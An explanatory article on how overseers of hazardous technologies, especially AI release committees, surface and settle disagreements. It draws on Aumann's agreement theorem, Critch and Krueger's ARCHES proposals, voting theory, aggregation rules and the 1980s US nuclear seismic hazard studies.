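# Structured disagreement resolution among overseers of powerful technologies

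## What do overseers disagree about, and what counts as resolving it?

Structured disagreement resolution is the use of set procedures to bring out and settle disputes among the people who oversee a hazardous technology. Overseers are people or bodies with a recognised role in judging or controlling a technology's risks, such as nuclear inspectors, medicines regulators, the boards that clear rockets for launch and, more recently, the committees that decide whether an AI company may release a new model. They frequently disagree because they work from incomplete evidence and often answer to different employers or publics. Some procedures ask experts for probabilities and combine them with a formula. Others use a guided discussion, a joint experiment, a formal appeal, a negotiated rule or an outside judge.

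OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, decides whether to release an AI model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards the model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The group may advise deploying the model, running more evaluations or adding stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Outsiders may also take part. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reported that US officials reviewed the company's Astra model before its release under a voluntary scheme that can give them access for up to 30 days.

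### Beliefs, values and plans

Suppose four people on such a committee must decide whether to release a powerful model. Each states her probability that the model will cause a severe failure in its first year, and the highest probability at which she would still vote for release.

| Member | Probability of severe failure | Highest acceptable probability | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1% | 3% | Release |
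| Security lead | 10% | 3% | Hold |
| Public-interest member | 1% | 0.5% | Hold |
| Product lead | 10% | 15% | Release |

The second number depends on what a member cares about. Let *B* be the value she puts on the benefits of release and *H* the harm of a severe failure, in the same units. If *p* is her probability of failure, she will think release worthwhile if *p* × *H* is smaller than *B*, so her ceiling on *p* is *B*/*H*. The engineer, whose ceiling is 3%, counts a failure as about 33 times as bad as release is good. For the public-interest member the factor is 200, and for the product lead it is about 7.

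The engineer and the security lead have a belief disagreement, a difference about facts or probabilities that evidence could in principle settle. They have the same ceiling, so they would vote alike if further tests brought their probabilities together. The engineer and the public-interest member have a value disagreement, a difference about which outcomes matter and how much. Both estimate a 1% probability, but they vote differently because they weigh the harm differently. The two-to-two split is a plan disagreement, a difference about what to do, whatever its source.

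Nobody could infer any of this from the vote, because the engineer and the product lead vote together although they differ on both numbers. Even perfect evidence would not make the committee unanimous. If new tests convinced everyone that the right figure was 1%, the security lead would change sides and the committee would vote three to one for release. If the tests convinced everyone that it was 10%, the engineer would change sides and the committee would vote three to one for holding.

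In real disputes, it is harder to separate disagreement about the probability of harm from disagreement about how much risk to accept. A member's ceiling on acceptable risk depends partly on factual beliefs, such as how large the benefits will be or whether a rival would soon release something similar anyway. And two probabilities conflict only if they refer to the same event, over the same period, with the same safeguards in place. OpenAI's framework removes some of that ambiguity by defining severe harm as at least thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

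Press accounts of arguments inside AI companies contain all three kinds of disagreement, usually without separating them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, relaying an Axios report with more than two dozen unnamed sources, describes staff who believe the safety problems of unreleased models are fixable and staff who want training to stop. The first position is a belief and the second is a plan, so a person could hold both by favouring a halt until the problems are fixed. Some employees also fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety, which is a worry about values.

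A release decision in September 2026 also mixed questions of fact and preference. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the authorised scope and continuing to work when a task gets difficult. Tests can measure how well a model does each, but how much persistence to give up for more restraint depends partly on what the company wants.

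Disagreements across a whole field can also mix beliefs with values. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, examined the dispute between researchers who work on present harms such as algorithmic bias and researchers who fear that people will lose control of future AI. The dispute is partly about whether developers will eventually be able to build uncontrollable agents. Those who fear a loss of control think they will, while those who work on present harms think the probability is negligible for the foreseeable future. Their values differ too. Those who fear a loss of control want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while those who work on present harms prioritize the people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Yet both groups support many of the same regulatory proposals. Bristow and colleagues also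 warn that the two camps are caricatures which overlap and disagree internally, so an overseer who infers a colleague's beliefs from her camp may well be wrong.

The committee of four can proceed from its tied vote in several ways. One is deliberation, in which members exchange reasons and may change their minds before a decision. The security lead might explain that her 10% depends almost entirely on whether the model's safeguards would survive a determined attacker. That question is a crux, a sub-question whose answer would change her view of the main question, and the committee can send it out for testing.

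Bridging means selecting statements or options that have support from people who usually disagree. An obvious candidate is to offer the model only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes this approach as under consideration, but it also reports researchers' warnings that even internal use of such models carries risks, so the approach might not persuade the security lead. Arbitration is a binding decision by a third party or a fixed voting rule. A committee of four needs a tie-break to arbitrate by majority.

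### The proposal of Critch and Krueger

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) proposed building a service for disputes like these. They set out 29 directions for technical research that might lower the risk of AI causing human extinction, and two of them address disagreement among overseers.

Direction 23 is a service that would help overseers of an AI system or another powerful process resolve disagreements about what is true. It would trace a disagreement to its sources, so that "truth prevails in the overseers' collective wisdom". The proposal's analogy is a person organising a workshop. When some invitees wrongly think the venue is hard to reach by car, the organiser corrects them. When two others disagree about whether a private conference falls on the same date, she doesn't know either, so she asks them to check with the people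 running it. A disagreement service would likewise need to correct known errors and send open questions to whoever can answer them. It might also detect that a conflict of interest was affecting one overseer's risk estimate, and then ask her to reflect on it or recommend that she stand aside from the decision. This last function is more delicate, because recommending that an overseer stand aside could tip a close vote.

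Critch and Krueger find grounds for optimism in theorems on when idealised reasoners must come to agree, and in studies of moderated discussion among laypeople.

Direction 24 covers cases where overseers still disagree after discussion has helped as much as it can. The aim is a plan that they will all carry out together without having to change their beliefs or values. Critch and Krueger compare this to a chief executive finding a course that meets every director's concerns to some degree, and to the standard bylaws that let company directors agree in advance on how one of them may leave if they fall out. The system has to weigh the overseers' conflicting preferences. It may also have to represent their differing beliefs explicitly, for which Critch and Krueger cite a 2017 result by Critch and Stuart Russell on subjectively Pareto optimal plans. A plan is subjectively Pareto optimal if no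 other plan would look better to one overseer without looking worse to another, each judging by her own beliefs. Overseers must also have no reason to regret speaking frankly, which might require letting them confide in the system without telling their colleagues.

A difference in beliefs can make a joint plan easier to find. Suppose an engineer and a security lead agree on a 60-day trial with vetted users, followed by withdrawal if testers break the safeguards and full release if they don't. The engineer wants release and expects the safeguards to hold, while the security lead wants withdrawal and expects them to fail, so both accept the plan.

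Critch and Krueger wanted such tools for four purposes, numbered Objectives 7.1 to 7.4. Objective 7.1 is collaborative governance, in which governments, companies and other groups exchange reliable information and commitments about the AI they oversee. Several institutions together know more than any one of them, and a committee drawn from them should give more weight to what they all care about, such as survival, than to any one institution's private aims.

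Objective 7.2 is to weaken the pressure to race. Two development teams may each believe their own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. If a trusted third party could get them to agree on who would probably win, they might merge, giving the likely winner slightly more influence. Critch and Krueger concede that this may be hard to do within antitrust law.

Objective 7.3 is to curb idiosyncratic risk-taking. One group might accept some danger to the public to advance its political agenda, and another might do so for a different aim. But a catastrophe would hurt both, so if both sit on the same body, both represent the interest in public safety. The argument depends on the groups having different temptations, because two companies that would profit from the same early release do little to restrain each other.

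Objective 7.4 concerns "existential safety systems", meaning organisations or automated tools whose main job is to protect the public from dangers on the largest scale. Examples would be a monitor of the world's manufacturing capacity for destructive technologies, or a body that issues shutdown commands to dangerous AI systems. Anyone who controlled such a system could misuse it, so there would be strong pressure to give many countries a share in running it. If those countries could not settle their differences, the system might never be built.

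Much of *ARCHES*'s discussion here consists of warnings. Institutions that depend on each other can fail together (fragility), and their operations can interact in ways that cause errors (interference). They can use cooperation to gain power over rivals or the public (collusion). They can also fall into groupthink, in which members adjust their judgement to fit the group's apparent consensus. Outside views may reduce groupthink within an institution, but it can return once the collaborators begin to see themselves as one large group. Adding members also makes coordination harder and can diffuse responsibility, so that nobody acts on a danger they all know about.

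The disagreement service would encourage groupthink if it pushed harder for agreement than for truth, and research on how people's beliefs change could help someone manipulate them. Direction 24 also works against Direction 23, because if a machine can always find a plan that everyone accepts, overseers lose a reason to find out who is right. Critch and Krueger warn that the overseers' beliefs could then become less accurate over time.

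*ARCHES* is a research agenda that isn't based on a trial of such a service, and it leaves open when joint oversight works better than separate oversight. Critch and Krueger cite as evidence studies of accidents in aviation, nuclear power and shipping, and of organisations that run dangerous operations with very few failures, such as nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They treat the authority to stop a system and a committee's ability to talk without the system listening as separate research problems.

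### Four ways a disagreement can end

"Resolved" can mean that the overseers agree on the facts, that they agree on a plan but not on the facts, that someone has made a binding decision, or that they have published a record of where they disagree.

OpenAI's handling of Astra ended in a finding of fact. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company slowed the model's release in August 2026 because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its framework. After more evaluations, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains this to mean that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a person directing every stage.

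The finding mattered for the plan because the framework sets requirements for each level. A model at the critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. A rule like this settles the value question early, so the overseers are left to argue about the facts. But the value question can reopen. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework between the warning and the finding. OpenAI was also judging its own product by a threshold it had set, and an outside regulator might have set a different one.

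Overseers can also agree on a plan without settling their deeper disagreements. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends that the two AI research camps pursue shared policy goals in this way, and borrows the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law to describe it. A less comfortable example is OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to go along with a US government request to limit the release of its next model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Anthropic, a rival, had already revoked access to two of its own models over a Commerce Department directive, so OpenAI may have been yielding as much as agreeing. Such a plan may not last once the circumstances that made it acceptable change.

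A binding decision settles what will be done without changing anyone's beliefs or values. If OpenAI's leadership rejects a recommendation, the advisory group may still think it sound, but the company's decision is settled. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) gives a reason to expect people to accept such decisions, which is that they will probably disagree less about how to decide than about the decisions themselves. This is a plausible conjecture.

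Procedural details can affect how a dispute ends. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting the results of AI tests, includes rules for disputes among its own contributors. If a comment period does not settle a proposal, a steering group votes by simple majority. A tie postpones the proposal for 30 days, and a second tie leaves the status quo in place. If a committee deciding on model releases used the same rule, repeated ties would keep a new model off the market but leave an existing one on sale.

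The *Evaluation Cards* rules also put every decision and its reasons in a public thread, where participants must declare conflicts of interest. A public record doesn't resolve a disagreement by itself, but it makes it harder to present a bare majority as a consensus, and it preserves each member's probability estimate so that it can be checked against later events.

### Accuracy, and why rare disasters defeat it

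A collective judgement is accurate to the extent that it matches what turns out to be true. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines this exactly for questions with a known answer. Two advisers propose different answers, one of them correct, and argue over several turns before a judge picks a final answer *ŷ*. The judge aims to maximise E[**1**{*ŷ* = *y\**}], where *y\** is the true answer and the term in square brackets is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Over many questions, this is the share the judge gets right, which an experimenter can calculate because she knows the answers.

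Overseers more often state probabilities, and a common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the committee releases its model and a year passes without a severe failure. The engineer's 1% then scores 0.0001 and the security lead's 10% scores 0.01, both close to a perfect 0. Over many forecasts, one can also check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If the forecasts are well calibrated, failures follow about one in ten of those that put the risk at 10%.

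There are too few cases to test estimates of severe failure against outcomes. The engineer's estimate is 1% and the security lead's is 10%, so a year without a severe failure is only 1.1 times as likely if the engineer is right (0.99 divided by 0.90). An observer who began with even odds would need to see about 32 independent releases of comparable models, all without a failure, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the engineer's favour. If the estimates were 0.1% and 1%, the observer would need about 330. A single failure would shift the odds tenfold towards the higher estimate, but the overseers' job is to prevent such failures.

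The decisions themselves create other obstacles. If the committee holds the model back, nobody learns what release would have done. If it adds safeguards because of the security lead's warning and nothing goes wrong that year, nobody can tell whether the warning was needless or the safeguards worked. Some of the harms at issue have never happened, as OpenAI acknowledges in its framework, so there is no past frequency to start from. And in the dispute between the engineer and the public-interest member, who agree on the probability, no outcome could show either of them to be wrong.

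Overseers can partly address this problem by forecasting smaller events that resolve soon, such as whether outside testers will defeat the safeguards within 30 days, so that their accuracy can be scored within months. This approach relies on the assumption that skill at forecasting these events carries over to catastrophes, which is hard to check because catastrophes are rare.

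## Should well-informed overseers end up agreeing?

Suppose the engineer puts the risk of severe failure at 1% and the security lead puts it at 10%. They tell each other their figures and their reasons, and neither changes their estimate, as often happens in meetings. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that this cannot happen between two ideal reasoners who began with the same assumptions.

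### Aumann's theorem

The two people must have a common prior, meaning that before seeing any evidence they would have agreed on the probability of every possible state of the world. Each must then use Bayes' rule to update her probabilities as evidence comes in, and the updated probability is her posterior. The posteriors must also be common knowledge: each person knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Under these conditions the two posteriors are equal, even if the two people have seen entirely different evidence.

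To prove this, let *E* be everything that is common knowledge between the two overseers. Any private evidence the engineer might hold within *E* must lead her to 1%, because otherwise her figure would not be common knowledge. Her average probability over all of *E* is therefore also 1%. The same reasoning gives 10% for the security lead. But they have the same prior, so both averages must equal the prior probability of failure given *E*, which cannot be both 1% and 10%.

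Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people regard every possible bias as equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. Once they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, one exchange may not be enough, but repeated announcements will eventually lead them to the same estimate.

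Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's estimate. Aumann describes four equally likely states, *a* to *d*, and an event that occurs in *a* and *d*. One person can tell only whether the state is in the pair *a*, *b* or the pair *c*, *d*. The other can tell only whether it is *d*. If the true state is *a*, their posterior probabilities for the event are 1/2 and 1/3, and they differ even though each can work out the other's figure. If they then speak in turn, the second person announces 1/3, which rules out *d*. The first person repeats 1/2, which rules out *c*, because in *c* she would now have said 0. The second person then moves to 1/2. Each announced a figure the other already knew, yet the announcements changed the second person's estimate. This is a reason for committee members to state their estimates aloud even when everyone has read them in the file.

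### How long the conversation takes

Two people with a common prior can come close to agreeing without telling each other everything they know, which might take a lifetime. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that they need to exchange at most on the order of 1/(*δε*²) messages for their estimates to come within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For estimates within ten percentage points with 90% probability, that is about 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. The bound does not depend on how much the two people know, and messages of two bits each are enough. This result contradicted Aaronson's initial suspicion that honest, rational people disagree because sharing everything they know would take too long.

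The formula holds because, while the two people are likely to be more than *ε* apart, each announcement is informative enough to reduce their expected squared error by at least roughly *δε*². The error cannot fall below zero, so this can happen only a limited number of times. With *N* people who pass messages through a network, the bound becomes *Nd*²/(*δε*²), where *d* is the largest number of steps between any two of them. Computation is a bigger obstacle than communication. Aaronson gives a method for reasoners with limited computing power, but its running time grows so fast as *ε* and *δ* shrink that he calls it impractical.

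His paper also describes a simple way to notice that the conditions have failed. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. If they meet Aumann's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It may be higher or lower, depending on what Bob knows, but she cannot predict which. So a security lead who is sure that the engineer will stay near 1% after hearing 10% already believes that the two do not meet the conditions.

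### When the starting points differ

Critics attack the common prior more than any other condition. Hellman (2013), in *Almost common priors*, asked what happens when it nearly holds. Hellman compares every prior that could have led to the engineer's present beliefs with every prior that could have led to the security lead's, and picks the closest pair. For two people, the "prior distance" is the largest gap between the probabilities that this pair gives to any one event. If the two overseers' posteriors are common knowledge, they can differ by at most the prior distance. So if 1% and 10% are common knowledge, the prior distance between the engineer and the security lead is at least nine percentage points.

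Hellman also proves that further evidence never increases the prior distance. Two people who began with different priors may now hold beliefs that a single prior could have produced. In that case, they cannot have common knowledge that they disagree.

These proofs set aside cases in which a new fact becomes common knowledge, which can make people disagree more. Suppose both overseers give a strange test result a 0.1% chance of appearing. The engineer thinks it would point to a harmless fault, and the security lead thinks it would point to a dangerous one. Before the test, their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. If they then see the strange result together, they disagree almost completely. Overseers of rare disasters are exposed to this problem because they seldom have a reason to compare their views on very unlikely events until one happens.

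### Agreement can leave evidence unused

Agreement doesn't guarantee that the overseers have used all their evidence. Suppose two overseers both start at a 50% probability that a system is unsafe. Each runs a separate test that is right 80% of the time, and the tests' errors are independent. Both results come back "unsafe". A single such result raises the odds from even to 4 to 1, so each overseer reports 80%. They agree at once, and averaging their reports still gives 80%. But the two results together raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

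Ideal reasoners would close this gap if they kept talking. An overseer who knows how accurate her colleague's test is can infer from the colleague's figure of 80% that it came back "unsafe". If she also knows that the two tests are independent, she will raise her own estimate to 94%. If both overseers had read the same test report, 80% would already be the right answer. A committee that records only the two figures cannot tell whether the right answer is 80% or 94%.

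In other cases, even ideal reasoners cannot settle a question by exchanging probabilities, though they could by exchanging reasons. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be adapted to an inspection. A safeguard fails if exactly one of its two components has been updated. One inspector knows whether the first component has been updated, and her colleague knows about the second. Each update is as likely as not, so each inspector puts the chance of failure at 50% and learns nothing from hearing the other's estimate. They could go on announcing 50% indefinitely, although they would know the answer for certain if each told the other whether her component had been updated.

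Collina and colleagues also identify a condition under which agreement reflects all the combined evidence. Roughly, whenever the combined evidence allows a better prediction than a constant guess, at least one party's own evidence must also improve on that guess, if only slightly. The two 80% tests meet this condition because each is informative by itself, but the inspectors' evidence does not, because neither component reveals anything about the safeguard without the other.

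### Weaker conditions than perfect rationality

Nobody can hold a prior over every state of the world. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the need for one with a condition on track records. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model take turns estimating a risk for each patient in a long series, and they learn the outcome after each conversation. Both must satisfy "conversation calibration". For instance, in the cases where the doctor has just said 30% and the model replies 40%, the event should happen 40% of the time.

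If both pass, then over enough patients their estimates come within *ε* of each other in at most 1/(*ε*²*δ*) rounds, in all but a fraction *δ* of cases. Their final estimates are also more accurate than either party's first ones. This matches Aaronson's bound without assuming a common prior. An ideal Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies the condition automatically, so the new theorem also covers the old case. The theorem requires a long run of similar cases with known outcomes, which hospitals have but overseers of severe failures do not.

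People can also begin without a common prior and talk until they have one. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a bound for this process that includes a term growing with the number of possible states of the world. Aaronson's bound had no such term, so people who start with a common prior need much less conversation.

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested some of these ideas on pairs of AI language models. Each model in a pair saw a map of the same maze with half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed every cell. In some runs the models exchanged only their preferred moves, and in others they exchanged a probability for each possible move. For three of the four models tested, stating probabilities worked no better than stating moves. The researchers then used 100 other mazes to learn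 how each model's probabilities tended to be wrong, and corrected the probabilities before passing them on. After four rounds, the success rate was at least twice the rate with uncorrected probabilities.

Some of that gain came from a simple pattern in the mazes. The exit was at the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For one model, a rule that only overrode choices of up or left did about as well as the full correction. Even with correction, the models performed far below networks trained on such mazes. The experiment supports the claim that probabilities help only when the listener can rely on them, but it used small puzzles with known answers.

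Shi and colleagues also prove that parties can lose information by exchanging votes instead of probabilities. In one version of their constructed task, three pieces of evidence are split between two parties. If the parties exchange probabilities, they recover the best possible estimate. If they exchange only their preferred actions, they repeat the choice suggested by the first piece of evidence, which differs a quarter of the time from the choice supported by all the evidence together.

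### Majority votes and shared errors

Many committees vote, and a theorem published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet partly supports this practice. If judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right more often than not, a majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. For example, if five judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if each judge is wrong more often than not, the majority becomes less reliable as the panel grows. If five judges are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

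This result depends mostly on the judges being independent. Suppose that in half the cases the judges all follow the same test report, which is right 70% of the time, and in the other half they judge independently. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, but the panel is right less often than it would be if the judges were always independent.

| Judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared report in half of cases |
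|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 21 | 97% | 84% |
| Very many | Approaches 100% | Approaches 85% |

Adding judges cannot raise the second panel's accuracy above 85%. Shared errors also weaken the evidence from a unanimous vote. Five independent judges who all agree are right almost 99% of the time, but if the five share a report in half of cases, their unanimous verdicts are right only 74% of the time.

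*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) examines what a person sees when she consults several independent AI systems, and counts a panel as split if at least two advisers are on each side. Larger panels are more often right and also more often split. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet the user sees a split in about 61% of them. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. This first happens at 14 advisers when each is right 70% of the time, and never happens at 80% accuracy or above.

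A split in a competent panel is therefore normal and does not prove that the method has failed. However, the majority is less reliable when the margin is narrow. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only about 85% of the time when the vote is eight to six. Sasahara and colleagues also suggest a check for shared errors. If a panel splits less often than independent advisers would, and neither easy questions nor unequal skill explains it, its members' judgments probably depend on each other. The paper's findings come from mathematics and simulations, and it contains no data on how people respond to split panels.

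Majority voting can cause problems even when nobody makes an error. Suppose a panel of three must release a model if its safeguards hold and its monitoring works, and withhold it otherwise.

| Member | Do the safeguards hold? | Does the monitoring work? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel's judgements are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent, because a majority accepts each condition for release but a majority also rejects release. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. They proved that no rule that gives every member equal influence and treats every proposition alike can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

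The panel can vote on each condition and let the decision follow, or vote directly on the decision, which may then contradict the majority views on the conditions. Suppose each member judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, independently. If both conditions are met, the panel releases the model 61% of the time when it votes on the conditions and 49% when it votes on the decision. If only one condition is met, it wrongly releases the model 17% of the time when it votes on the conditions and 11% when it votes on the decision. A panel that fears a dangerous release more than a needless delay therefore has a reason to vote on the decision, although it may then struggle to publish coherent reasons.

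### Plans that pay whoever predicts better

When overseers lack a common prior, there is always a bet that each expects to win. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that a good joint plan usually contains something like such a bet.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this plan.

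Critch and Russell prove that this pattern is general. A subjectively Pareto optimal plan, in which neither party can gain in her own eyes unless the other loses in hers, chooses the action that maximises

*w*₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[*U*₂].

Here *w* is a party's starting weight, P is the probability she gave to what has since been observed, and E[*U*] is how well she expects the action to serve her interests. Whoever predicted the observations better gains weight. If both parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, which is an older result by the economist John Harsanyi.

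Suppose that, before the 60-day trial with vetted users, the engineer gives a 10% chance that testers will break the safeguards, the security lead gives 60%, and their interests have equal weight. If the safeguards hold, the weights shift in the ratio 0.9 to 0.4, so the engineer's interests count for 69% and the security lead's for 31% in what happens next. If the testers succeed, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.6, and the security lead's interests count for 86%. The trial works because it produces a clear result soon. A year without a severe failure would move the weights only from 50–50 to about 52–48, because the engineer gave that outcome a 99% chance and the security lead gave it 90%.

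The party that proves wrong ends up worse off under this arrangement. In the cake example she gets nothing, although an even split would have given her 20. In the release plan, the security lead loses influence over later decisions, including some on which she may be right. She could also lose it through bad luck, because even if 60% was the correct figure, the safeguards would hold in 40% of such trials. Critch and Russell note that the scheme depends on both parties honouring the plan after one of them has lost, and they leave for later work what happens when the parties keep some control over the plan.

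A neutral observer might not like the bargain either. Someone who thinks the cake is equally likely to be red or green would expect Alice and Bob to get 15 each from the bet, which is less than the 20 each from an even split. The plan looks better to both only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. Overseers also usually act for other people. If a public-interest member forecasts badly, the formula gives less weight to the interests of the public she represents, even though the public made no forecast.

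### Which conditions real overseers fail

Aumann's theorem does not apply to disagreements about values, such as the one between the engineer and the public-interest member, who already agree on the risk.

On questions of fact, the common prior is the hardest condition to meet. Aaronson points out that there was a time before any influence one might blame for a difference in priors, such as a career or a teacher. The difference would then be one of experience, which people could in principle share. In practice, an engineer and an inspector with 20 years in different trades cannot list everything behind their hunches. Aumann adds that people who respect each other may also disagree because each thinks the other makes systematic errors.

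Overseers with a common prior could still disagree if they were unaware that they shared it. According to *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, a usual argument for common priors shows only that rational people reason from the same prior, not that they know what it is. An overseer who is unsure of her colleague's prior cannot infer the colleague's evidence from the colleague's estimate.

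She also has to believe the figure. A committee member whose employer profits from release has a motive to understate the risk, so her colleagues may discount what she says even if she is honest.

A committee can address some of these failures. It can ask members for probabilities as well as votes, and have them tell each other their estimates and the tests behind them, so that they don't settle on 80% when the evidence supports 94%. Independence is harder to arrange if all the overseers rely on test results from the company that built the system, because a flaw in those tests will mislead them all. Adding another member who reads the same results does not help, but a separate test by an outside evaluator might.

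## How do structured expert procedures turn disagreement into an estimate?

Overseers may still disagree after exchanging probabilities and reasons, but a rule that bars release above a set level of risk needs a single figure. An aggregation rule is a formula that combines their estimates into one. Suppose three overseers put the chance of serious failure at 1%, 5% and 30%, and their organisation bars release above 10%. The mean of their estimates is 12%, so the organisation must hold the model back. The median, or middle estimate, is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 5.8%, so either would allow release. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the organisation converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability.

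The rules also react differently when one overseer changes her estimate.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 30% | 12% | 5% | 5.8% |
| 1%, 5%, 60% | 22% | 5% | 8.5% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 30% | 11.7% | 5% | 1.3% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest estimate and hardly moves when the lowest one falls. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low estimates, so one extremely confident optimist can pull it far down. The median doesn't move when the highest or lowest estimate becomes more extreme, which protects the committee from exaggeration but could also lead it to ignore a well-founded warning.

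The best rule depends on why the overseers disagree. If they hold three rival theories of how the safeguards work, exactly one of which is true and each equally likely, the mean is correct, because a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 30% contributes ten percentage points by itself. The geometric mean of odds has the advantage that if a new test halves each overseer's odds of failure, it also halves the combined odds. The committee therefore gets the same answer whether it combines the estimates before or after the test, which is generally not true of the mean. None of the three rules can give a figure above the highest estimate, so none could have turned the two overseers' independent reports of 80% into the correct 94%.

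A committee that picks its rule after seeing the estimates can pick the verdict too, so it should settle the rule beforehand.

### Two studies of the same earthquakes

US nuclear regulators encountered this problem on a large scale in the 1980s. The US Geological Survey had advised them that an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might happen elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. Two studies then estimated the annual probability that shaking at each nuclear site east of the Rocky Mountains would exceed a given strength. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) did the other for the electricity industry.

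The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body that reviewed the episode, reported that the studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order. But Livermore's mean estimates were consistently higher, and the gap ran to orders of magnitude. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) points out that the medians were much closer. Agreement on the ranking was not enough, because the size of the hazard affected decisions about how to design plants and whether to strengthen existing ones.

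The two teams had questioned their experts differently. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) describes Livermore's experts as working mostly alone. They filled in written questionnaires, received the data they asked for and did not meet in workshops. EPRI put its experts into teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, and gave every team the same database. It also held workshops on the data and on rival hypotheses. Livermore used a second panel of experts for ground motion (how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake), whereas EPRI used its own analysts.

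Livermore first traced the gap to technical choices. The teams had used different minimum earthquake sizes and different models of ground motion, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil conditions. The National Research Council observed that these choices explained how the answers came to differ, but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore pointed to how it had drawn judgements from its experts.

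One fault in Livermore's study involved a standard formula for how often earthquakes occur, log₁₀*N* = *a* − *bM*, where *N* is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or more. Estimates of *a* and *b* tend to rise and fall together, but the study did not properly account for this. Suppose an expert thinks *a* is 3.5 or 4.5 and *b* is 0.9 or 1.1, pairing high with high and low with low. Her two pairs imply an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more every 79 or 126 years. An analyst who treats *a* and *b* as unrelated will also mix high values with low ones. The high *a* with the low *b* implies an earthquake every eight years, and averaging all four combinations gives a rate 3.6 times as high as the average of the two pairs she meant.

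The other fault was that a single dissenter could have too much influence on the mean. One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts gave estimates far outside the range of the other four, which greatly changed the mean. If four experts put an annual probability at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 21 times the other four's figure. Budnitz and colleagues warn that equal weighting can produce an answer that nobody, including the dissenter, thinks represents the field.

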